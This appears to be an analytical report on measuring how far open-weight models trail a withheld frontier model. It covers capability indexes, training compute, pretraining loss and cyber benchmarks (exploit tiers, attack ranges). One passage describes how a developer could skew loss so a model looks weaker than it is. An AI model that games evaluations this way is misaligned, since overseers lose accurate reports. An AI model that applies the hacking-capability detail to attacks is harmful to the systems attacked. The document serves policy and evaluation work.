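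Raschka's figures, the most recent, use Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.1's result was 93 days old, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached this level "within 93 days", but its weights had been public for 29 of those days.

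The lags Raschka reports for open models at release show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. Ergo came out four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro but was much further behind, so a single new release shows little about how far behind the best open model is.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the date each organization counts from. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, performed similarly to GPT-5. Epoch's table puts Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, less than two points above GPT-5. The two organizations therefore agree fairly closely about how strong open models were that month. CAISI's figure of eight months matches the time between the releases of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whereas Epoch counts from the latest date on which the best closed model was no better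 than the open one. This may not explain the whole difference, since CAISI also reports a gap of roughly eight months between the American and Chinese frontiers as a general pattern.

The indexes are also built differently. CAISI uses a simpler form of item response theory, in which tasks differ in difficulty but not in how sharply the chance of success rises with a model's capability. For the DeepSeek evaluation, it gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A benchmark on which open models do badly can therefore count for more in one index than in another. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about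 93% of the time.

Strengths also differ between developers. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' scores in each field with their general scores. An index with more programming and less mathematics would rank these models higher. A closed Claude model and an open model with the same general score could therefore differ noticeably in software engineering.

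An index can also change its tests between versions. Artificial Analysis has done this with its Intelligence Index, which is why Raschka chose the Progress Index instead. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index in late October. By 4 December, EconoTimes reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. New, stronger closed models explain at least part of this change. If a parity rule named only "the Intelligence Index", without a version, people could dispute whether different tests explain the rest.

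Some analysts reject a continuous index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to an era. A benchmark's creators design it to separate the models of the time, developers improve their models' scores until it saturates, and everyone moves on to new benchmarks. The analysts divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and give each era its own set of benchmarks. They conclude that in each era, open models have matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era.

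The study of 17 benchmarks found the opposite trend. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has grown since. Both findings could be true. Open developers may be getting faster at copying the first model of each new kind while the best closed models pull further ahead. The first comparison is closer to the case of a frozen withheld model, which also stays fixed while others catch up. But it covers only three eras, and so only two changes from one era to the next, and Cloutier and colleagues say they chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste.

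### Public and private questions

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. They can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a familiar test rises. Private benchmarks, whose creators keep the questions secret, make both harder. If open-weight developers rely more on public tests than closed developers do, an index made largely of public tests will understate the lag. Epoch says there is some evidence of this and lists it as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

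The study of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, measured the difference directly. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and defined the lag as the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same thresholds in January 2025, which gave lags of 4.3 months. About 110 measurements produced the estimates of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

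The difference is large, but training on public questions may not account for all of it. Several testers run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. All the reasoning benchmarks in the study were private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as an effect of secrecy. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised closed models' scores. Many benchmarks lacked results for some important models. Claude Opus 4.7 first judged which comparisons were still fair, and the authors overruled it in some cases. Almost all the data came from Epoch's collection, so the public result is not independent support for Epoch's four-month figure.

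On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On the tests in CAISI's evaluation, which the agency chose before seeing any results, it was about eight months behind. It scored one to five points higher than Opus 4.6 on three public mathematics tests, but 16 points lower on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote, and 17 points lower on the restricted questions of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

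However, these tests also differ in difficulty, and open models may fall behind on hard tests whether or not the questions are secret. CAISI's collection of hacking challenges is public, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on it by 14 points, as estimated from a subset of the tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 63% or less on every test with a large gap, while both models scored above 90% on the mathematics tests.

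A parity rule should therefore not accept a match that rests only on public benchmarks. If it uses an index, it should also require a separate score on private tests that neither developer has seen. Testers also need to run the open model on their own machines, as CAISI did, so that poor hosting does not make the model look weaker than it is.

### When a withheld model has no score

An index can place a model only if someone has tested it enough. ECI requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range are poor evidence of a model's level. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons including safety, and that its lag estimate excludes models without enough public results. Its May table lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without an ECI score. Estimates of the lag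 behind "the frontier" therefore measure only the lag behind models that outsiders can test.

New open models can also be missing, which can make the gap look larger than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no score in the same table about five weeks after its release. In October 2025, Epoch thought the current gap probably looked larger than it was because Epoch lacked enough results for gpt-oss-120b and another recent open model.

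Developers can calculate an index score themselves. In April, Anthropic (2026) included an ECI-style comparison in the Mythos Preview system card, a document describing the model's tests. The next day it revised the section's wording to distinguish its version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks, from Epoch's public one. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that a statistical consultant had to read the values off a plot because Anthropic had not published them as numbers.

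Anthropic's scores are also not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page from outside Epoch. The page explains that most of the models in Anthropic's calculation came from Epoch's data, while most of the benchmarks were internal, with little overlap between the two sets. Item response theory relies on that overlap. If few models have taken both sets of tests, the calculation cannot precisely estimate how hard one set is relative to the other, so the withheld model's position becomes uncertain.

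Another option is to use a public model of the same class, such as Claude Fable 5, as a stand-in for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5's score on the Progress Index when its weights were released on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's launch and 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Published lags behind public models will tend to underestimate the wait for a withheld model, because that wait also includes the time until a public closed model matches it.

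Fable 5 is an imperfect stand-in for the withheld model, partly because its safeguards flag some requests. An evaluator can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those requests instead, or count the refusals as failures. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the fallback to Opus 4.8 happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Either choice can lower Fable 5's score, which would make an open model look closer to the withheld one than it is.

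The developer can solve the problem by giving an independent tester access. CAISI's nine scores for Mythos Preview show that this is possible but takes many tests. Four of the nine were above 90%, which left five informative scores. Two of those five came from hacking tests, and without them the model would have only three, one fewer than ECI requires. When it announces the restriction, a developer that plans to use an index should arrange tests hard enough for the withheld model.

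### What an index should decide

A general index is most useful for deciding when to start expensive testing. A developer could order dangerous-capability tests as soon as an open model comes within an agreed number of points of the withheld model, and the margin can be generous. The developer pays for an unnecessary round of tests if testing starts too early, and the public waits longer for the weights if it starts too late, but neither mistake releases a dangerous model.

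The developer should also set a date in advance to start testing open models, because the index may miss one that has only one strong skill. Epoch warns that highly specialized models can receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field. Published lags between closed and open models range from about two to ten months. For a model withheld in April 2026, a matching open model would therefore arrive between June 2026 and February 2027, counting from the announcement. Testing should begin near the start of that range, with a quick check of each leading open model released afterward.

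There is a reasonable case for giving the index more weight. Outsiders can calculate it from published code, so the developer has less chance to pick a convenient test. It also draws on many more results than a hacking test with 41 tasks or a cyber range with ten attempts. Most importantly, it covers skills that nobody thought to test for danger. If open models match the withheld model at writing exploits but remain well behind overall, the withheld model may be ahead in some other harmful skill. The index would therefore help to check the fourth premise of the marginal-risk argument, which tests of named skills cannot fully check.

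These advantages support using the index to block a release, not to approve one. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before opening its weights. Its general score is therefore weak evidence of whether attackers already have the hacking skill for which Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. A rule could require open models to match the withheld model on the index as well as on every dangerous skill, so that a clear lead on the index would keep the weights closed. The drawback is that a lead from harmless subjects such as pure mathematics would also delay release. That delay seems worth accepting if the developer withheld the model because of broad or poorly understood dangers, but it is harder to justify if the concern was a single skill that testers can measure well.

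## Using training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute and pretraining loss come from the training process, so they don't require a model's answers to test questions, as a capability index does. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so lower is better. A developer can work out both without asking the model to do anything harmful. The developer can also estimate compute before training starts, from the number of chips it plans to use and how long it will run them.

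### Counting operations

Outsiders can estimate compute when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

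6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Closed developers rarely publish either number, so estimates for their models are much rougher.

An open-weight model can outperform a withheld model that used more training compute. The simplest compute rule, which is to declare parity once an open-weight model has used as much compute as the withheld one, therefore fails. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 table, GPT-4, from March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than six times as many as DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 has a higher ECI score. The contrast is greater for newer models.

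| Model | Weights | Release | Estimated operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.96 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.43 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.22 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. It also scored about the same as Grok 4, an xAI model released six months earlier that used an estimated 86 times as much compute. Epoch marks its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but even if the Grok 4 figure were ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 would have roughly matched Grok 4 with about a ninth of the compute.

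Laws that apply only above a compute threshold can also miss capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. By Epoch's estimates, that threshold would cover GPT-4 but still miss DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

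### Adjusting for better training methods

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying raw compute by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If a model used *K* operations, *t* years have passed since that date, and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

effective compute = *K* × *g*^*t*.

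*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind ECI, estimated *g* at about six in December 2025. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so with GPT-4's release as the reference date, the multiplier is 6^1.75, or about 23. DeepSeek-V3's effective compute is then 7.6 × 10²⁵, or 3.6 times GPT-4's. The two models rank in the same order by ECI score.

The formula also gives the time a developer with less compute would need to match a frozen model. If the withheld model used *r* times as much compute as the open developer can afford, the open developer has to wait until efficiency has grown by a factor of *r*:

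*t* = ln *r* / ln *g*.

For a developer with a tenth of the compute, that is ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

Open models have been catching up faster than this, with published lags of about two to ten months. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 by Epoch's estimates, which implies a wait of 16 months at a sixfold yearly gain. But Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, passed GPT-5 within nine. If compute and that yearly gain were all that mattered, a four-month lag would mean that open developers had 55% as much compute as closed ones.

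The figure of six is doubtful. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, which is less than a doubling each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need more than three and a half years to catch up.

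But Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, over 500,000 times fewer than Kimi K2.5. Some improvements work much better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A model design called mixture of experts might save only 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. No single multiplier would then fit both a large developer and a small one.

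Using a multiplier that depends only on the date also means assuming that every developer knows the same methods. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If Anthropic is right, the standard multiplier understates the effective compute of its withheld models, and outsiders have no way to correct the error.

### Why open models catch up sooner

Part of the explanation is that the difference in compute may be smaller than people think. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a closed model used five times as much compute as an open developer can afford, instead of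 ten, the predicted wait falls from 15 months to 11.

The disclosure doesn't show how much compute Mythos Preview used. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says the 10²⁶ figure includes later training stages. But another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out there that the figure covers only "most" of the models Anthropic released, so Mythos and Fable may well have used more.

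Open developers' training runs are also growing, while a withheld model stays fixed. If an open developer starts with a tenth of the withheld model's compute and triples its budget every year, its effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress, grows 18-fold a year, and it catches up in under ten months. Epoch's estimates suggest slower growth, since Kimi K2.5 used only 1.8 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 had 13 months earlier. At that pace, catching up would take about a year.

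Distillation saves far more compute. A developer collects answers to many questions from another company's stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce them, so the weaker model does not have to discover solutions by trial and error. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens of such answers takes 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a hundredth of one percent of what pretraining took. The count leaves out everything that went into building the stronger model, so an open model's training compute can greatly understate the work behind its abilities.

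Rivals can distill only from a model they can query. They could not query Mythos Preview, but since June 2026 they have been able to query Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Its safeguards should limit what they can learn about hacking. Distillation may therefore help open models catch up in general ability sooner than in the dangerous skills that lead developers to withhold a model, so a lag measured on public models could underestimate the lag in those skills.

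Open developers can also gain a lot from post-training, which covers every stage after pretraining and is now largely reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gives the same compute estimate for the open models GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, released less than three months apart, but GLM-4.7 scored three points higher. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence by itself. Measurements of pretraining loss show the effect of post-training more clearly.

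### Perplexity as a yardstick

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that pretraining loss falls predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute. Loss also falls when they find better pretraining methods. It can therefore capture both parts of effective compute, the amount of compute and the efficiency of the methods, at least for pretraining, without anyone having to count operations or guess a multiplier.

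To calculate the loss, testers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each correct next token. In an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model reads "I really like" and the testers look up its probability for "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. If the correct tokens had probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%, the loss would be

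(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.92) / 3 = 1.00.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here gives about 2.7. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity, and people often use "perplexity" loosely for both.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. The post gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on unseen code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. This means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

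Pachocki wanted to use perplexity to pace AI development. Developers would agree on limits, defined partly by perplexity, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Nobody has proposed perplexity as a test for releasing withheld weights, but it would have the advantage that a developer can publish the loss of a model that no outsider may use. Anthropic did so in December for three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

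Converting a difference in loss into months is harder because the rate at which loss falls can change. METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. An open model that trailed by 0.02 would be about 11 months behind at the old rate and about seven weeks behind at the new one.

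The sudden change may not last, and it may reflect OpenAI's circumstances more than progress in AI generally. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied all the research it had accumulated. gw offers this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, the faster rate is a poor guide to when open developers will reach a given loss.

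### When equal loss hides unequal ability

Replying to Pachocki in a December article, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them: loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing how they train the model or format the test, and a cap on it would push them toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The first two are serious problems for a parity rule, but the third matters less because such a rule doesn't cap anyone's training.

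Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

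The mismatch can last for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 scores nearly 28 points higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-5.2 until an open model matched its loss, a model no better than GPT-4 could have met the condition.

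Loss is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured it on their own code, so oaoage notes that only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Even on the same text, average loss per token can mislead because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.10. The second model looks worse, but its total loss is 220 against 225, so it predicted the file slightly better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters makes the two models comparable on that file.

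*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. For a parity test, the developer of the withheld model would have to let that party run the model on the dataset. Testers would also need the version of each model from before post-training, because post-training changes a model's predictions. Open developers do not always publish that version.

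Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero even when Z comes next in the text, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its average loss is infinite too. Yet it remains almost as useful as before. Auditors would spot this trick, but the researchers expect subtler versions, and they think it may be unclear whether a company is cheating when it changes its training objective or its tokens. In a parity test, the developer of the withheld model could use such methods to make the model look weaker than it is, and so publish it early.

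### The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai's two models are the clearest evidence against using pretraining compute or loss to decide whether open-weight models have caught up. Both models have the same pretraining compute and loss because they share a base model, but Z.ai reports that the earlier one scored 24.4 on ExploitBench and the later one 54.4.

SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that Z.ai credits further training for the model's gains in coding. The company gave the model programming tasks in simulated developer workstations, and some of the tasks took days. AI agents built the workstations from real software projects and wrote the tasks, and another agent checked that each task had a solution. GLM-5.3 then did 50% better than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's internal test of coding agents.

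Counting the compute for this extra training would not help much. Z.ai has not said how much it used, but if it was a fifth of the amount used for pretraining, effective compute would rise by 20%. At a sixfold yearly gain, that equals about five weeks of progress in methods. Nobody would predict from this that the model's score on a hacking test would more than double, as Z.ai reports it did. Z.ai had an interest in a large improvement, but its scores would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

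Pretraining still matters because, in Raschka's account, it gives the model knowledge, which post-training lets the model access and the software around it lets it apply. A strong base model with poor hacking scores may therefore need only more post-training to become dangerous. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If an open model's loss is close to the withheld model's, testers should expect its scores to rise quickly and test it again soon.

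### Compute as a trigger for testing

Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when to run dangerous-capability tests. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 document on managing the risks of its models, required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If better methods raise effective compute sixfold a year, they produce a fourfold increase on their own in about nine months. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold and added a second trigger for testing, six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. It measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. Under a similar rule, GLM-5.3 could have gone untested, because Z.ai made its improvements in less than six months and without a new base model.

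The version in force since July 2026 bases one of its main thresholds on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold when capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. This measure avoids the problems of counting operations, but it compares a company with its own past, so it cannot show whether someone else's open model matches a withheld one.

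A parity rule could still use compute and loss as reasons to start testing. If an open developer announces a training run as large as the withheld model's, or publishes a base model with a similar loss, the withholding developer should book testers before the weights come out. Every major open release should get at least a quick check of the relevant dangerous skills, even if its training run was small or it reuses an old base model.

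## Testing cyber skills directly

A test of an open model's hacking skill has to cover several stages of an attack. An attacker finds a flaw in a program, confirms it by making the program crash, and then builds an exploit that uses it. Taking over an organization also requires moving from machine to machine through its network. A model that handles one stage easily can fail almost completely at the next, so a claim that an open model has caught up should state which stages it covers.

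### Finding flaws and reproducing crashes

Reproducing a known flaw is the easiest of these skills to score. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) tests models on 1,507 flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, the model gets a written description and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that crashes the program. The same input must not crash the fixed version, because that crash would come from a different fault. A model's score is the percentage of flaws it reproduces. The flaws are all memory errors, because automatic tools can detect those reliably, and they are mostly in C and C++ programs. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

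In CyberGym's original tests, even the best combinations of model and tools solved only about 20% of the tasks. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated. It estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, so a perfect score is unrealistic. Saturated tests like this one added to the confusion over GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, because both models scored near the maximum despite a large difference in their ability to build exploits. A high CyberGym score is now necessary for parity but provides little evidence of it.

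Finding an unknown flaw is harder to score, because no one knows how many flaws a real program contains, so testers can't count the ones a model missed. In one CyberGym setting, the model gets no description and may look for any flaw. Wang and colleagues ran agents this way on 431 projects and found 25 flaws that nobody had reported. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the scoring problem by testing whether a model can find, reproduce and repair 920 known flaws from 139 projects.

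Evidence from real software is hard to interpret. After Project Glasswing began, 21 large organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited library for transferring data. The startup AISLE reports that small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, but this doesn't show parity, because recognizing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it.

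Open models may well be closest to Mythos Preview in discovering flaws. A fair test of this would give each model the same unfamiliar code and the same budget. People would then have to check every reported flaw, because Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

### Building an exploit

A crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually wants control of the machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets toward that goal. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model gets the vulnerable version, a short description of the flaw and the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call, to build the most powerful exploit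 it can. V8's normal defenses stay on.

The test divides progress into 16 abilities on five tiers. Tier 1 is the top.

| Tier | What the model has to demonstrate | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 |
| 4 | Its input makes the faulty version misbehave, but not the fixed one | 3 |
| 3 | It has limited control inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that contains damage | 4 |
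| 2 | It has control over memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | It can take over the program and run code of its own | 2 |

Software checks every ability, without a human or AI judge. For the higher tiers, the checks use new random values each time, so a model can't pass by claiming success or reusing an answer it saw earlier.

CAISI reports the percentage of abilities a model demonstrates across all 41 flaws. The two lowest tiers contain five of the 16 abilities, so a model that always caused a crash and never got further would score about 31%. GLM-5.2 scored lower, at 21.4%, but it may still have reached higher tiers on a few flaws, which an average cannot show. A model that takes over the program for half the flaws and gets nowhere with the rest has the same average as one that always gets halfway, but only the first gives an attacker working exploits. Testers should therefore publish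 the number of flaws at each tier next to the average.

That count separates the models much more sharply. In Lee and Brumley's main test, Mythos Preview used 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, and none of the eight public models did so with any. GPT-5.5 did so with one flaw when the researchers let it use OpenAI's own command-line tool.

ExploitGym, the other recent test of exploit-writing, is broader but gives no credit for partial progress. It contains 898 past flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, and a model passes only if its exploit runs unauthorized code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks within two hours each, using the intended flaw and with some defenses turned off. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before announcing Mythos Preview, succeeded on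 15.

### Attacking a whole network

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company. It has about 20 machines in four connected networks, and the attacker starts with access to one part of the range. Its expert builders set out a chain of 32 steps that ends in full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model's score is the average number of steps it completes per run. AISI also counts the runs that reach the end.

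A chain of steps magnifies small differences between models. Suppose a model gets past each step with probability *p* and that one failure ends the run. It then completes

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²

steps on average, and finishes the whole attack with probability *p*³².

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

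Two models with per-step success rates of 95% and 98% would look nearly the same on a set of short tasks, yet one would finish the range almost three times as often as the other. Open models can therefore appear to have caught up on short tasks well before they can carry out whole attacks. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one.

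### AISI's comparison of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which cover skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, reverse-engineering compiled programs and breaking weak cryptography. It sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them.

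| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

These 70 come from a suite of 96, and AISI used the smaller set so that it could compare new models with old ones. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models solved just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025, when a model first completed an expert task.

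AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones and looked for the closed models whose results were closest to those of the two leading open models at the time.

| Open model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

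AISI put the lag at four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. GLM-5.2 kept up with its closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels, although the evidence at the top level is limited. That level has only eight expert tasks, so a single task that one model always solves and the other never does changes the difference between them by 12.5 percentage points.

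All the closed models in these matches came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If open developers took four months to match ordinary progress, they could take longer to match a jump. Opus 4.6 had 15 successes on ExploitGym and Mythos Preview had 157, which gives some idea of how far behind Mythos Preview an open model at Opus 4.6's level would be.

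AISI treats the result from The Last Ones as weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has only a few ranges. The short tasks gave each model 350 attempts at 70 separate problems. Ten runs on one range all begin with the same steps, so a single step that the model cannot do will stop all of them. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11, so its runs showed almost nothing about whether it could have done the later steps. AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges, which strengthens the evidence.

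For a parity rule, the range is still the more relevant test, because a long attack is much closer to the harm than a short task. The range results are weak evidence so far, but testers could strengthen them by using several ranges and starting some runs partway through the attack chain, so that one difficult step doesn't keep them from testing the later ones. Until then, it is safer to assume the longer lag of seven months.

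### CAISI's assessment and its scale

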